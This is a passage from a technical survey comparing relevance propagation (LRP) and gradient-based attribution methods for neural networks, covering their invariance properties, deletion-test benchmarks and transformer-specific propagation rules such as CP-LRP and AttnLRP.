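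The 2025 paper *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* argues that such maps represent the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. That would make them useful for finding which parts of a picture the network has processed, but they could no longer be read as dividing the network's output score among the inputs.

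### Bounds on the size of relevance

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, present the weak dependence on weights as an advantage. They studied how far attribution values can range, which matters when one averages maps over many altered copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does. Under the positive-only rule, if the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1, no input can receive less than 0 or more than 1. For alpha-beta rules with β above zero and n layers, the range is at most

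2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1).

With β = 1 and five layers, the bound is 768, which is loose but does not depend on the weights. The corresponding bound for the gradient in a ReLU network is twice the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, so it increases with the weights. The bound for the gamma rule holds only if γ is large enough to keep negative contributions from cancelling too much of the positive ones.

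Part of this contrast comes from starting the LRP pass at 1. If it starts from the score, doubling all the weights in a five-layer network without biases multiplies both the relevance and the gradient by 32. Scale also made a large difference in the experiments. For each of 1,000 images, the study averaged maps over two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies and measured the distance between the averages. On ResNet-50, the median distance was about 450 to 1,800 times larger for the squared gradient than for the positive-only rule. After every average was scaled to the same length, the ratio fell to between 2 and 5 across three networks. When the gradient was compared with the β = 1 rule instead, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 2.2, so in some cases the gradient was at least as stable.

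The paper also uses the bounds to explain why LRP maps change so little in randomization tests. The robustness to large weights it describes is closely related to what Sixt and colleagues consider a failure to reflect the network. However, limiting the size of the values doesn't determine their pattern, since a map could stay between 0 and 1 and still be completely different for every class. The patterns converge because non-negative columns are mixed.

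Stability also depends on tuning. The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that faithfulness deteriorates when β is too high or γ is too low. For one transformer-based image classifier, for example, it describes γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. At γ = 1,000, the gamma rule is almost the same as the positive-only rule, so the setting that gives a clean map is close to the one for which the rank-one argument is strongest.

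### Two networks for one function

Leaving LRP-0 also makes the explanation depend on how the network computes its function. For inputs that are zero or positive,

A = ReLU(x1 + x2) and B = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1)

always give the same score. At (1, 1), both give 2. The positive-only rule divides A's score into 1 and 1. In B, the first middle neuron has an activation of 3 and the second an activation of 1, which the output subtracts. The rule ignores the negative connection, so the first neuron gets the whole relevance of 2 and divides it in the ratio 2 to 1. The shares are 1.33 and 0.67.

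LRP-0 gives x1 and x2 relevances of 1 each in both networks, because it equals gradient times input, and the gradient and input are the same for A and B. In B, it assigns relevances of 3 and −1 to the middle neurons. The first passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, and the second passes −1 to x1.

This protection depends on including the biases in the denominators. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) are also the same function, with a score of 1 at (3, 1). With the biases included, LRP-0 assigns 3 to x1 and −1 to x2 in both networks. Without them, it assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first and 2 and −1 in the second. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes LRP in general as violating implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same explanation, but LRP-0 with biases in the denominators meets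 this requirement for ReLU networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat implementation invariance as an axiom, so they count any violation against a method regardless of its other merits. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, no experiment on their inputs and outputs can tell them apart, so any difference between their attributions must reflect something other than how the score depends on the inputs. This reasoning is persuasive if the explanation is supposed to describe the network's behaviour.

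The other view is that an explanation may legitimately describe the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, define faithfulness in terms of the process by which a model reaches its prediction, and A and B reach the score through different steps. Someone who wants to edit or prune network B needs to know about its second middle neuron, which A does not have. But this view doesn't justify the positive-only rule in the example, which gives the subtracted neuron no relevance even though the subtraction is the distinctive step in B. LRP-0 describes the two computations differently in the middle layer but still gives the inputs the same shares in both networks.

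Some users first convert the network to a standard form. A common case is batch normalization, which after training multiplies and shifts a layer's values by constants. Users can merge these constants into the weights and biases of a neighbouring layer without changing the network's function. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) calls this step canonization and describes it as arguably improving explanations for simple architectures such as VGG and ResNet. Canonization removes one avoidable source of disagreement, but it would not turn network B into network A.

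### Manipulating the map

None of these rules protects a map from deliberate manipulation. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that an almost imperceptible change to an image can make the explanation resemble an unrelated target picture while keeping the classifier's output nearly the same. They adjusted the pixels step by step to bring the map closer to the target while penalising any change in the output. The attack worked on both gradient and LRP maps.

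Multiplying by the input does little to protect gradient times input, and therefore LRP-0, from manipulation. The altered image is nearly the same as the original, so a large change in the product has to come from the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness to the strong curvature of the network's function, which lets the gradient change sharply over a short distance. Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the explanation made the maps harder to manipulate.

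## Which scores do better in tests on image, text and scientific networks?

Researchers usually compare attributions with the deletion test, which removes features in order of attributed importance and measures how fast the network's score falls. Bach and colleagues ran an early version on black-and-white images by flipping one pixel at a time. In 2015 Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs and used it for the first large comparison of LRP with gradient maps. Most direct comparisons on images and sentences date from the next few years, so they used networks that are small and old-fashioned by current standards.

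### From a heatmap to a number

For an image, the test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with uninformative values and compute the score again.
3. Replace the next region in the already altered image, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the falls in the score over all the steps and all the images.

Samek and colleagues call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one image it is

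AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L,

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. A ranking that puts the most important regions first makes the score fall early, which gives a larger AOPC.

In the small network, the raw gradient (1.5, 1, 2) ranks x3 first, while the LRP-0 shares (3, 0.5, 0) rank x1 first. The table shows the test for both rankings with a baseline of zero.

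| Order of removal | Score after each removal | Fall from 3.5 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 (raw gradient) | 3.5, 1, 0 | 0, 2.5, 3.5 | 1.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 (LRP-0) | 1, 0, 0 | 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 2.38 |

The raw gradient does worse because the first input it removes is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Gradient times input ranks the inputs in the same order as LRP-0, so it gets the same result. No deletion test can distinguish these two methods in a ReLU network, so whenever LRP-0 beats the raw gradient there, gradient times input does too.

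Which ranking does better in a deletion test can also depend on when the test stops, and a single number doesn't show this. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in two orders, one given by integrated gradients and the other by how much removing each pixel alone changed the score. The second order changed the score more at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients order had changed it more. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle of the image mattered much, but that deleting several together lowered the score.

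### The 2015 comparison on photographs

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mainly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. One network classified the ImageNet photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, which they replaced with random values, stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the replacements ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and ran the test with the squares in random order as a control.

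The image tests compared LRP with the raw gradient, reduced to a single unsigned number per pixel, and with deconvolution. Deconvolution, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, also sends a signal backwards through the network, but it sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU regardless of whether the neuron was on.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. The raw gradient did worse than random order on SUN397 but clearly better on MIT Places, at least for the first replacements, even though the network was the same. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's training on MIT Places, which may make its gradients less meaningful for photographs from another collection.

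LRP did better even though Samek and colleagues did not optimise its settings. They took them from the original LRP paper, using the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 (in the later notation) and the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. The epsilon rule gave slightly better results than the alpha-beta rule.

The comparison doesn't establish how much the propagation rules contributed, because it left out gradient times input, which the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 closely resembles in a ReLU network.

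Samek and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap highlights the relevant regions and little else. As JPEGs, the ImageNet heatmaps averaged 13 kilobytes for LRP, 18 for deconvolution and 22 for the raw gradient. A small file indicates that a heatmap is uncluttered, but not that it is faithful, since a blank heatmap would compress best.

The poor result for gradients is compatible with the discovery that a tiny change to a whole image can flip a classifier's decision. Such a change moves every pixel in a particular direction, which the gradient gives. The deletion test instead measures which small regions matter when arbitrary values replace them.

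### Strange images and the choice of replacement

A photograph with 100 squares of random noise is an extreme case of the unnatural inputs that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. The network's score for it may fall merely because the picture looks strange.

The random order is only a partial control. It adds the same amount of noise, so any extra fall under a heatmap's order must come from where the squares are. But their position also affects how strange the picture looks. The same number of squares forms one large patch of noise with a new outline if the heatmap is compact, but isolated specks if it is scattered. LRP maps tend to be more compact than gradient maps, so the two methods damage the picture differently, and comparing each with a random order does not remove that difference.

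Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, raise a related objection for weather and climate models. Physical laws link the inputs, so changing one variable alone can produce a state that never occurs in the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically linked variables as a group.

Even where strangeness plays no part, the choice of replacement can decide which method wins. Suppose that a linear classifier looks at one dark pixel, d = 0, and one bright pixel, b = 1, and computes

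f = 3 − 3·d + b.

The score is 4. The raw gradient has magnitude 3 at the dark pixel and 1 at the bright pixel, so it ranks the dark pixel first. LRP-0 and gradient times input both give the dark pixel 0 and the bright pixel 1, so they rank the bright pixel first. The table shows the AOPC of both rankings for three replacements.

| Replacement | Dark pixel first (raw gradient) | Bright pixel first (LRP-0) |
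|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| White (1) | 2 | 1 |
| Random values from 0 to 1, on average | 1.17 | 0.83 |

LRP-0 scores better than the raw gradient when the test replaces pixels with black, but the raw gradient scores better with the other two replacements. This is because LRP-0 and gradient times input take zero as their reference. A deletion test that also replaces features with zero measures the effect that these methods estimate, so it favours them over a method without a reference.

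### Retraining after deletion

In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to get around the problem of strange inputs. The method replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with such patches, they are no longer unusual inputs. If accuracy still drops sharply, the removed pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

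In one set of experiments, removing the pixels chosen by the raw gradient or by integrated gradients harmed the network's performance no more than removing random pixels. Removing the pixels chosen by averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image did more harm than random removal. The experiments did not include LRP, so they weaken the case for plain gradient maps but do not show that LRP would have done better.

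ROAR is flawed because it tests a newly trained network instead of the one the attribution explains. Suppose two pixels each reveal the class, and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful attribution marks the left pixel. When that pixel is deleted, the new network learns to use the right one and remains just as accurate, so the faithful attribution scores poorly. An attribution that marked both pixels would score much better, although the original network ignored the right one.

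Deleting pixels can also leave information behind. If the pixels marked in photographs of dogs form a dog's outline, the patch that replaces them has the same outline, and the new network can learn to recognise it. Accuracy then stays high because the attribution located the dog precisely.

Deletion without retraining tests the network being explained, but on inputs unlike its training data. ROAR removes that mismatch by training a new network on the altered images, so it no longer tests the original one. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which pixels carry information about the class in a collection of images, while deletion without retraining comes closer to showing what a particular network used.

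### Deleting words from film reviews

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) reports a deletion test on text. The network was an LSTM that read each sentence in both directions and sorted it into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. It chose the right class for 46.3% of the test sentences, and its accuracy was 82.9% when it only had to tell positive from negative.

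The network represents each word by 60 numbers. For LRP, a word's relevance is the sum of the relevances of those numbers. Arras and colleagues compared LRP with the squared raw gradient, summed in the same way. To delete a word, they replaced all 60 numbers with zeros. They deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words and tracked accuracy instead of the score.

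They computed both attributions for the sentence's true class and ran the test in two directions:

- For sentences that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest values first. Accuracy should fall quickly if these words supported the right answer.
- For sentences that the network had got wrong, they deleted the words with the lowest values first. Accuracy should rise if these words had counted against the right answer.

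LRP had the larger effect in both directions. On the misclassified sentences, deleting words by their squared gradient worked worse than deleting them at random.

This failure occurs because a squared gradient cannot be negative. Its lowest values therefore mark words that hardly affect the score, and deleting them changes little. Under LRP, the lowest values are negative and mark words that count against the class. For the class "very positive", the words with the highest LRP values included "funnier", "charm" and "polished", and those with the lowest included "wrong", "forgettable" and "shame". The words with the highest squared gradients included "broken-down" and "mournfully", and those with the lowest were words such as "into" and "what".

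The second direction therefore tests whether an attribution has a sign, and any unsigned attribution would have failed it. Gradient times input has a sign, but the experiment did not include it. Replacing a word with zeros also matches the zero reference built into LRP's basic rules. The experiment is good evidence that LRP beats the squared gradient at finding words for and against a class, but it does not show how much the propagation rules contributed.

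Arras and colleagues gave all the relevance at the LSTM's gates to the signal. Elsewhere they used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.001 and let the biases absorb their share of the relevance. A variant that spread the biases' share over the inputs did slightly worse. They recommend not spreading it, based on these same test sentences, but the difference between the two versions was small compared with LRP's lead.

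### Comparisons with gradient times input and integrated gradients

Ancona and colleagues included the stronger gradient methods in a test that they named Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it for a given n if, for every set of n features, the attributions of those features add up to the change in the score when zeros replace all of them together:

Σ_(i in S) R_i = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero).

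When n equals the number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness with a baseline of zero. When n = 1, it requires each feature's attribution to equal the change in output when that feature is removed. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compared satisfies it for all n unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot also represent the interactions between features.

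They therefore measured the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in the score. For each input and each n, they computed it over 100 random sets of n features. They then averaged the results over about a thousand inputs, with n ranging from one to about 80% of the features.

For n = 1 in the small network, the removal effects are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Their correlation is above 0.99 with the LRP-0 shares (3, 0.5 and 0) and −0.19 with the raw gradient (1.5, 1 and 2). Correlation ignores differences of scale, so a method can score 1 without its values equalling the removal effects.

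The networks included two classifiers for photographs, two for film reviews, and classifiers for handwritten digits with four different activation functions. The comparison covered gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP with the epsilon rule, and removing one feature at a time. It left out the raw gradient used in saliency maps, because they take its absolute value, which hides negative evidence.

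No method did best in every test. Removing one feature at a time best predicted the effect of removing very small sets of features, as its definition guarantees, but it did worse as the sets grew. On the simpler networks, the other methods better predicted the effect of removing many features together. On one network for film reviews, all the methods agreed almost perfectly because the network was nearly linear. On Inception V3, the largest image classifier in the study, none of the methods based on a backward pass predicted well whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

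These results remove much of LRP's apparent lead in the earlier comparisons. The epsilon rule could not have outperformed gradient times input in ReLU networks. But Ancona and colleagues did not test rules, such as the gamma or positive-only rule, that differ from gradient times input in these networks, so other experiments are needed to show whether those rules improve on it.

In 2022, Rao and colleagues joined images of different classes into a grid, without deleting anything, and measured how much of the attribution for one class fell on the cell that showed it. They extended this approach in 2023. Their comparison included LRP, the raw gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. LRP's rank depended on its configuration, so a result for one set of rules doesn't apply to LRP in general.

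This dependence is to be expected, because the positive-only rule can produce nearly identical maps for every class, and such maps would mark the objects in every cell.

Attribution outside the right cell is not always an error, because the network may respond to the other images. Rao and colleagues therefore also built a stricter version in which the score for a class can depend on only one cell, so any attribution elsewhere must be wrong. This version can expose errors in other methods, but it does little to show whether the raw gradient or LRP is better. Both work backward only along existing connections, so both give zero to the disconnected cells.

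### A change of strategy in an Atari game

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared LRP with the raw gradient on networks that played Breakout. In this Atari game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. An efficient strategy is to clear a tunnel at the side of the wall so the ball gets behind it and keeps hitting bricks without the player's help.

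They trained six networks and saved each at 200 stages of training. Every saved version received the same recorded frames from a game, so that differences between the maps could not come from differences in play. To measure the emphasis on an object, they computed

r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) · (area of the frame / area of the object).

An object that covers 1% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance has r = 10.

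Relevance concentrated first on the ball and then on the paddle. After about 40 to 50 stages, it also increased on the tunnel, as the networks began building tunnels. A smaller network that never mastered this strategy never emphasised the tunnel. The raw gradient did not respond to the tunnel at any stage. It was strongest beside the ball instead of on it, which Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret as showing where the ball would have to be to change the predicted reward most.

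This evidence is qualitative, despite the measurements. Lapuschkin and colleagues knew the networks' strategy and found that the LRP maps were consistent with it. They did not fill in the tunnel to see whether the predicted reward changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the networks depended on those pixels.

The result here also depends on the choice of LRP rules, not only on using LRP instead of gradients. A cleared tunnel is black, and these networks represent black pixels as zero. LRP-0 and gradient times input would therefore have given the tunnel no relevance, however important it was, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used the squared-weight rule in the lowest layer and the positive-only rule above it. Because the squared-weight rule ignores pixel values, the result is better evidence that neurons receiving input from the tunnel had become relevant than that particular tunnel pixels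 had.

Another experiment in the same work tested an LRP map by altering the images. It used an older kind of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, which recognised horses about as reliably as a neural network did. LRP traced many of its decisions to a source tag in the corner of the photograph, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. In the examples tested, cutting out the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a photograph of a car made the classifier label it a horse. This confirms that the classifier relied on the tag, as the LRP map indicated. The experiment included no gradient map, so it doesn't show that a gradient would have missed the tag.

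### Tests with a known answer

Higgs and colleagues avoid deletion by using a system whose equations are known. The Lorenz-63 system describes how three variables change over time, and it is a standard example of chaos in weather research:

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the three values 0.25 time units ahead. Its predictions accounted for 99.99% of the variance in data held back for testing.

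Because the equations are known, one can compute how each future value responds to a small change in each present value without consulting the network. Let J_oi be this physical derivative for output o and input i, s_i the present value of the input and s′_i its baseline. Higgs and colleagues built a separate reference for each of three families of methods:

| Reference | Formula | Methods it matches |
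|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | J_oi | Raw gradient |
| Attribution with a built-in reference | s_i · J_oi | Gradient times input, LRP |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | (s_i − s′_i) · average of J_oi on the path from s′ to s | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

Shapley values come from the cost-sharing rule that divided the minimum of two inputs equally.

Each family agreed best with its own reference. Except for the positive-only version of LRP, the sizes of the attributions correlated with those of the matching reference at 0.86 to 0.99. With a reference from another family, the correlation dropped to between 0.19 and 0.33. The signed values of the raw gradient barely correlated with those of gradient times input and LRP (−0.08 to 0.02). Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families are answers to different questions, not approximations of a single true explanation.

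Neither the raw gradient nor relevance does better overall in the study. The raw gradient is the better choice for finding out how an error in today's measurements would affect the forecast, because its reference represents that effect. Finding out how today's values contributed to the forecast requires one of the attribution methods and a decision about what the contributions are relative to.

The epsilon and gamma variants of LRP had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. The positive-only variant had a correlation of 0.68, even though it used the positive-only rule in just one layer and the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1 in the rest. Higgs and colleagues chose these rules as common examples. They warn that favouring positive contributions can distort explanations of physical systems, where the outcome often depends on a balance between opposing effects.

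However, the design could not have shown that a propagation rule improves on gradient times input. The reference for LRP is gradient times input with the physical derivative in place of the network's, so a rule that departs from that formula will tend to match the reference less closely, whatever its other merits. The references also describe the physical system instead of the network. If the network has learned the wrong derivatives, a faithful explanation of the network should differ from the references.

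Most of the explanations agreed least with their references in the stable parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors do not grow quickly there, so a network can forecast well with wrong derivatives. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the network's gradients match the physics.

A simpler kind of known answer comes from a function that adds up a separate effect for each input,

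f(x) = Σ_i c_i(x_i), with c_i(0) = 0.

Here the exact contribution of input i, relative to zero, is c_i(x_i). Mamalakis and colleagues used such functions for a synthetic benchmark in 2022. According to Higgs and colleagues, this benchmark showed that sensitivities and contributions are different quantities.

The methods can give different scores even for a function without interactions, such as c(x) = x². At x = 3, the exact contribution is 9. The raw gradient is 6, gradient times input is 18, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 9. Gradient times input is twice the exact contribution because the slope at x = 3 is twice the average slope between 0 and 3.

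LRP's result depends on how the rule treats the biases. A ReLU network can approximate x² for positive inputs by summing many neurons of the form ReLU(x − t), each with a different threshold t and a small positive weight to the output. At x = 3, the output is about 9. With the biases in the denominators, LRP-0 equals gradient times input and assigns about 18 to x and −9 to the biases. The positive-only rule leaves the biases out and assigns all the relevance, about 9, to x, because x is the only input to each neuron. The positive-only rule is therefore more accurate than gradient times input in this example. But the example is as favourable as possible to the rule, because neurons in a trained network usually combine many inputs, and the rule must then also divide the relevance among them.

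## Does relevance track importance better for the inputs of transformers?

Most of the networks in these tests consisted of weighted sums and simple activation functions. In ReLU networks of this kind, LRP-0 and gradient times input are the same. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also normalize their activations and multiply them by one another. Gradient times input handles both operations badly, and LRP needs additional rules for them, so these tests do not show which method works better on transformers.

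### How a transformer processes its input

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. In each layer, attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. A token's attribution is usually the sum of the attributions for the numbers in its embedding.

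In attention, each token j takes in information from other tokens i. For each pair, the layer multiplies a list of numbers derived from token j (the query) entry by entry with a list derived from token i (the key), then adds up the products to get a match strength q_ij. The softmax function, which also converts logits into probabilities, turns these match strengths into positive attention weights p_ij that add up to 1 for each token j.

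The output for token j is the weighted average y_j = Σ_i p_ij·v_i, where p_ij is the attention weight and the value vector v_i is a linear function of token i's current representation. Unlike the weights learned in training, attention weights change with each input.

Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a stable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and scales and shifts them by learned constants. A simpler version, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

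### Why normalization breaks gradient times input

Doubling all the inputs to such a division also doubles the denominator, so the output stays the same. For any function with f(c·x) = f(x) for every positive c, the derivative with respect to c is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative at c = 1 is

Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i = 0.

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions. It is zero whatever the value of f, so these attributions cannot divide up the score.

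For example, let f = x1/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x1² + x2²). This is RMSNorm up to a constant factor. At (3, 4), the norm is 5 and f = 0.6. The derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384. If one treats the norm as a constant 5, the function becomes x1/5 and gradient times input gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

Treating the norm as constant restores conservation but ignores how inputs suppress one another. Setting x1 to zero lowers f by 0.6, as this method predicts. But setting x2 to zero raises f from 0.6 to 1, because x2 had been enlarging the denominator. The ordinary derivative predicts this rise well, while the constant norm assigns x2 no relevance.

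*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives how much relevance is lost in layer normalization. If V is the variance of the inputs and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero, a fraction ε/(V + ε) of the total relevance passes through. With V = 1 and ε = 0.000001, this is about one millionth.

Attention causes a different error, which also occurs in a simple product. For f = a·b, gradient times input assigns a·b to each factor, so the total is twice the output. Attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the tokens, so a token can receive credit twice for the same product. Ali and colleagues prove, under a simplifying assumption, that the total changes by an amount that depends on the covariance between the match strengths and the token vectors.

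### Constant denominators and constant attention weights

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating part of the network as fixed during the backward pass. In normalization they hold the denominator constant, and in attention they hold the attention weights constant. Each operation is then linear, so the basic LRP rule applies. For attention it is

R(x_i) = Σ_j [x_i·p_ij / Σ_k x_k·p_kj] · R(y_j).

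Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Its attention rule assigns no relevance to the attention weights, just as LRP assigns none to the gates in LSTMs. No relevance therefore reaches the queries and keys, so a token that affected the output only through the attention weights gets none.

Software can implement both rules by blocking the gradient through the denominators and attention weights, then computing gradient times input. CP-LRP is therefore gradient times input for a version of the network that treats those denominators and weights as constants.

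The method differs from ordinary gradient times input in only two places, so Ali and colleagues could test the effect of each difference. They replaced every token in a text with a placeholder, then restored the original tokens in order of attributed relevance. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise early, which increases the area under the probability curve. The table shows this area for two collections of film reviews and one of tweets.

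| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Constant denominators only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalization rule. The attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient times input on IMDB. With both rules, the method beat gradient times input on all nine datasets, which also included dialogues, molecules and handwritten digits. It did so again in a second test, which removed features from least to most relevant and measured how much the output changed.

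Unlike the earlier comparisons with squared gradients, this experiment isolates the effect of the propagation rules, which clearly helped. Ali and colleagues also found that the sum of the attributions was close to the score under the new rules, and they attributed the small differences to biases. For gradient times input on the digits, the sum almost tended to fall as the score rose.

### Relevance through softmax and products

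*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating attention weights as constant leaves part of the decision unexplained. The paper keeps the treatment of normalization and derives it from deep Taylor decomposition with a reference point of zero. At zero, each normalized output changes only with its own input, so it passes its relevance to that input unchanged. The paper also adds two rules for attention.

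The product rule divides relevance equally between two activations that multiply each other, because the product is zero if either factor is zero. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same split. In attention, each product p_ij·v_i of an attention weight p_ij and one component v_i of the value vector gets its share of the output's relevance, and half of that share goes to each factor.

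The softmax rule carries the attention weight's half back to the match strengths. If R_i is the relevance of attention weight p_i, then match strength q_i gets

q_i · (R_i − p_i·Σ_k R_k).

This is a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input, and it does not conserve relevance among the match strengths. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by pointing out that softmax does not output zero when all its inputs are zero. With N tokens, it then gives each one an attention weight of 1/N, which they treat as a hidden bias that should absorb some of the relevance.

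Suppose a token reads from two others, whose match strengths are 1.1 and 0 and whose values are 4 and 0. The attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3. The table shows how this output is divided between the first token's value and its match strength.

| Method | Value | Match strength | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.82 | 3.82 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.91 |

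Under AttnLRP, the attention weight receives 1.5, and the hidden bias of the softmax absorbs about 1.09 of it. Both shares are half of those from gradient times input, so the two methods would rank these parts in the same order. They differ in how much relevance this step passes on relative to other paths through the network.

Every method gives the second token a score of zero because its value and match strength are both zero. But the token still receives a quarter of the attention, and masking it would raise the output from 3 to 4.

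### AttnLRP against other methods

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods with two deletion tests on each input, one removing the most relevant parts first and the other the least relevant first. If the ranking is faithful, the model's score falls quickly in the first test and slowly in the second. They measured the area between the two score curves, so larger is better, and a random ranking gets about zero.

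The image model was ViT-B-16, a transformer that treats patches of a photograph as tokens. The language model, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, classified film reviews and predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles.

| Method | ImageNet photographs | IMDB reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
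| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best on all three tasks, and gradient times input was barely better than a random ranking on the two text tasks. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many altered copies of the input, scored 4.71 on photographs. Achtibat and colleagues did not run it on the large language models because it requires too much computation.

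AttnLRP leads CP-LRP for different reasons on images and text. On photographs, AttnLRP used the gamma rule in the linear layers, and adding the same rule to CP-LRP raised its result from 2.53 to 6.06. The new attention rules added only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues describe tuning γ as crucial for image transformers. They found little visible noise in language models and used the epsilon rule for them, so the lead on text cannot come from the gamma rule.

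Neither this comparison nor the one by Ali and colleagues includes the raw gradient. SmoothGrad, the closest method tested, did badly. The evidence that LRP beats the raw gradient in transformers is therefore mostly indirect, although LRP outperforms the stronger gradient methods by a large margin.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested the methods on a question-answering dataset that marks the answer in the text. For Mixtral 8x7b, the token with the highest relevance fell within the answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP, compared with 50% with CP-LRP and 56% with gradient times input. Mixtral sends each token through a few of several specialised subnetworks, and selecting them adds more softmax functions and products. For Flan-T5-XL, which lacks these parts, AttnLRP scored 94% and CP-LRP 91%. However, this test measures plausibility, since it assumes that the model found the answer where a person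 would look for it.

### Agreement with removing one token at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* instead evaluates attributions by how well they predict the effect of removing each token individually.

The paper first proves that AttnLRP's product rule can give different explanations for the same function. For example, f = x1·x2·x3 outputs 24 at (2, 3, 4), and the rule splits relevance equally between the two factors of each product. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, then x3 gets 12 and x1 and x2 get 6 each. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), then x1 gets 12 and x2 and x3 get 6 each.

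| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Removal effect | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Gradient times input gives each input 24, which equals the effect of removing it, although the three values add up to three times the output. Achtibat and colleagues also state their rule for any number of factors. Applying it to all three inputs at once gives each one 8, however the network groups them. The dependence on grouping therefore comes from applying the rule one operation at a time. They suggest a similar remedy, treating larger blocks of attention as a single unit.

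To see whether the problem occurs with learned weights, the researchers trained a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax. Without softmax, multiplying the queries by the keys first gives the same output as multiplying the keys by the values first. The AttnLRP maps for these two orders correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with the removal effects.

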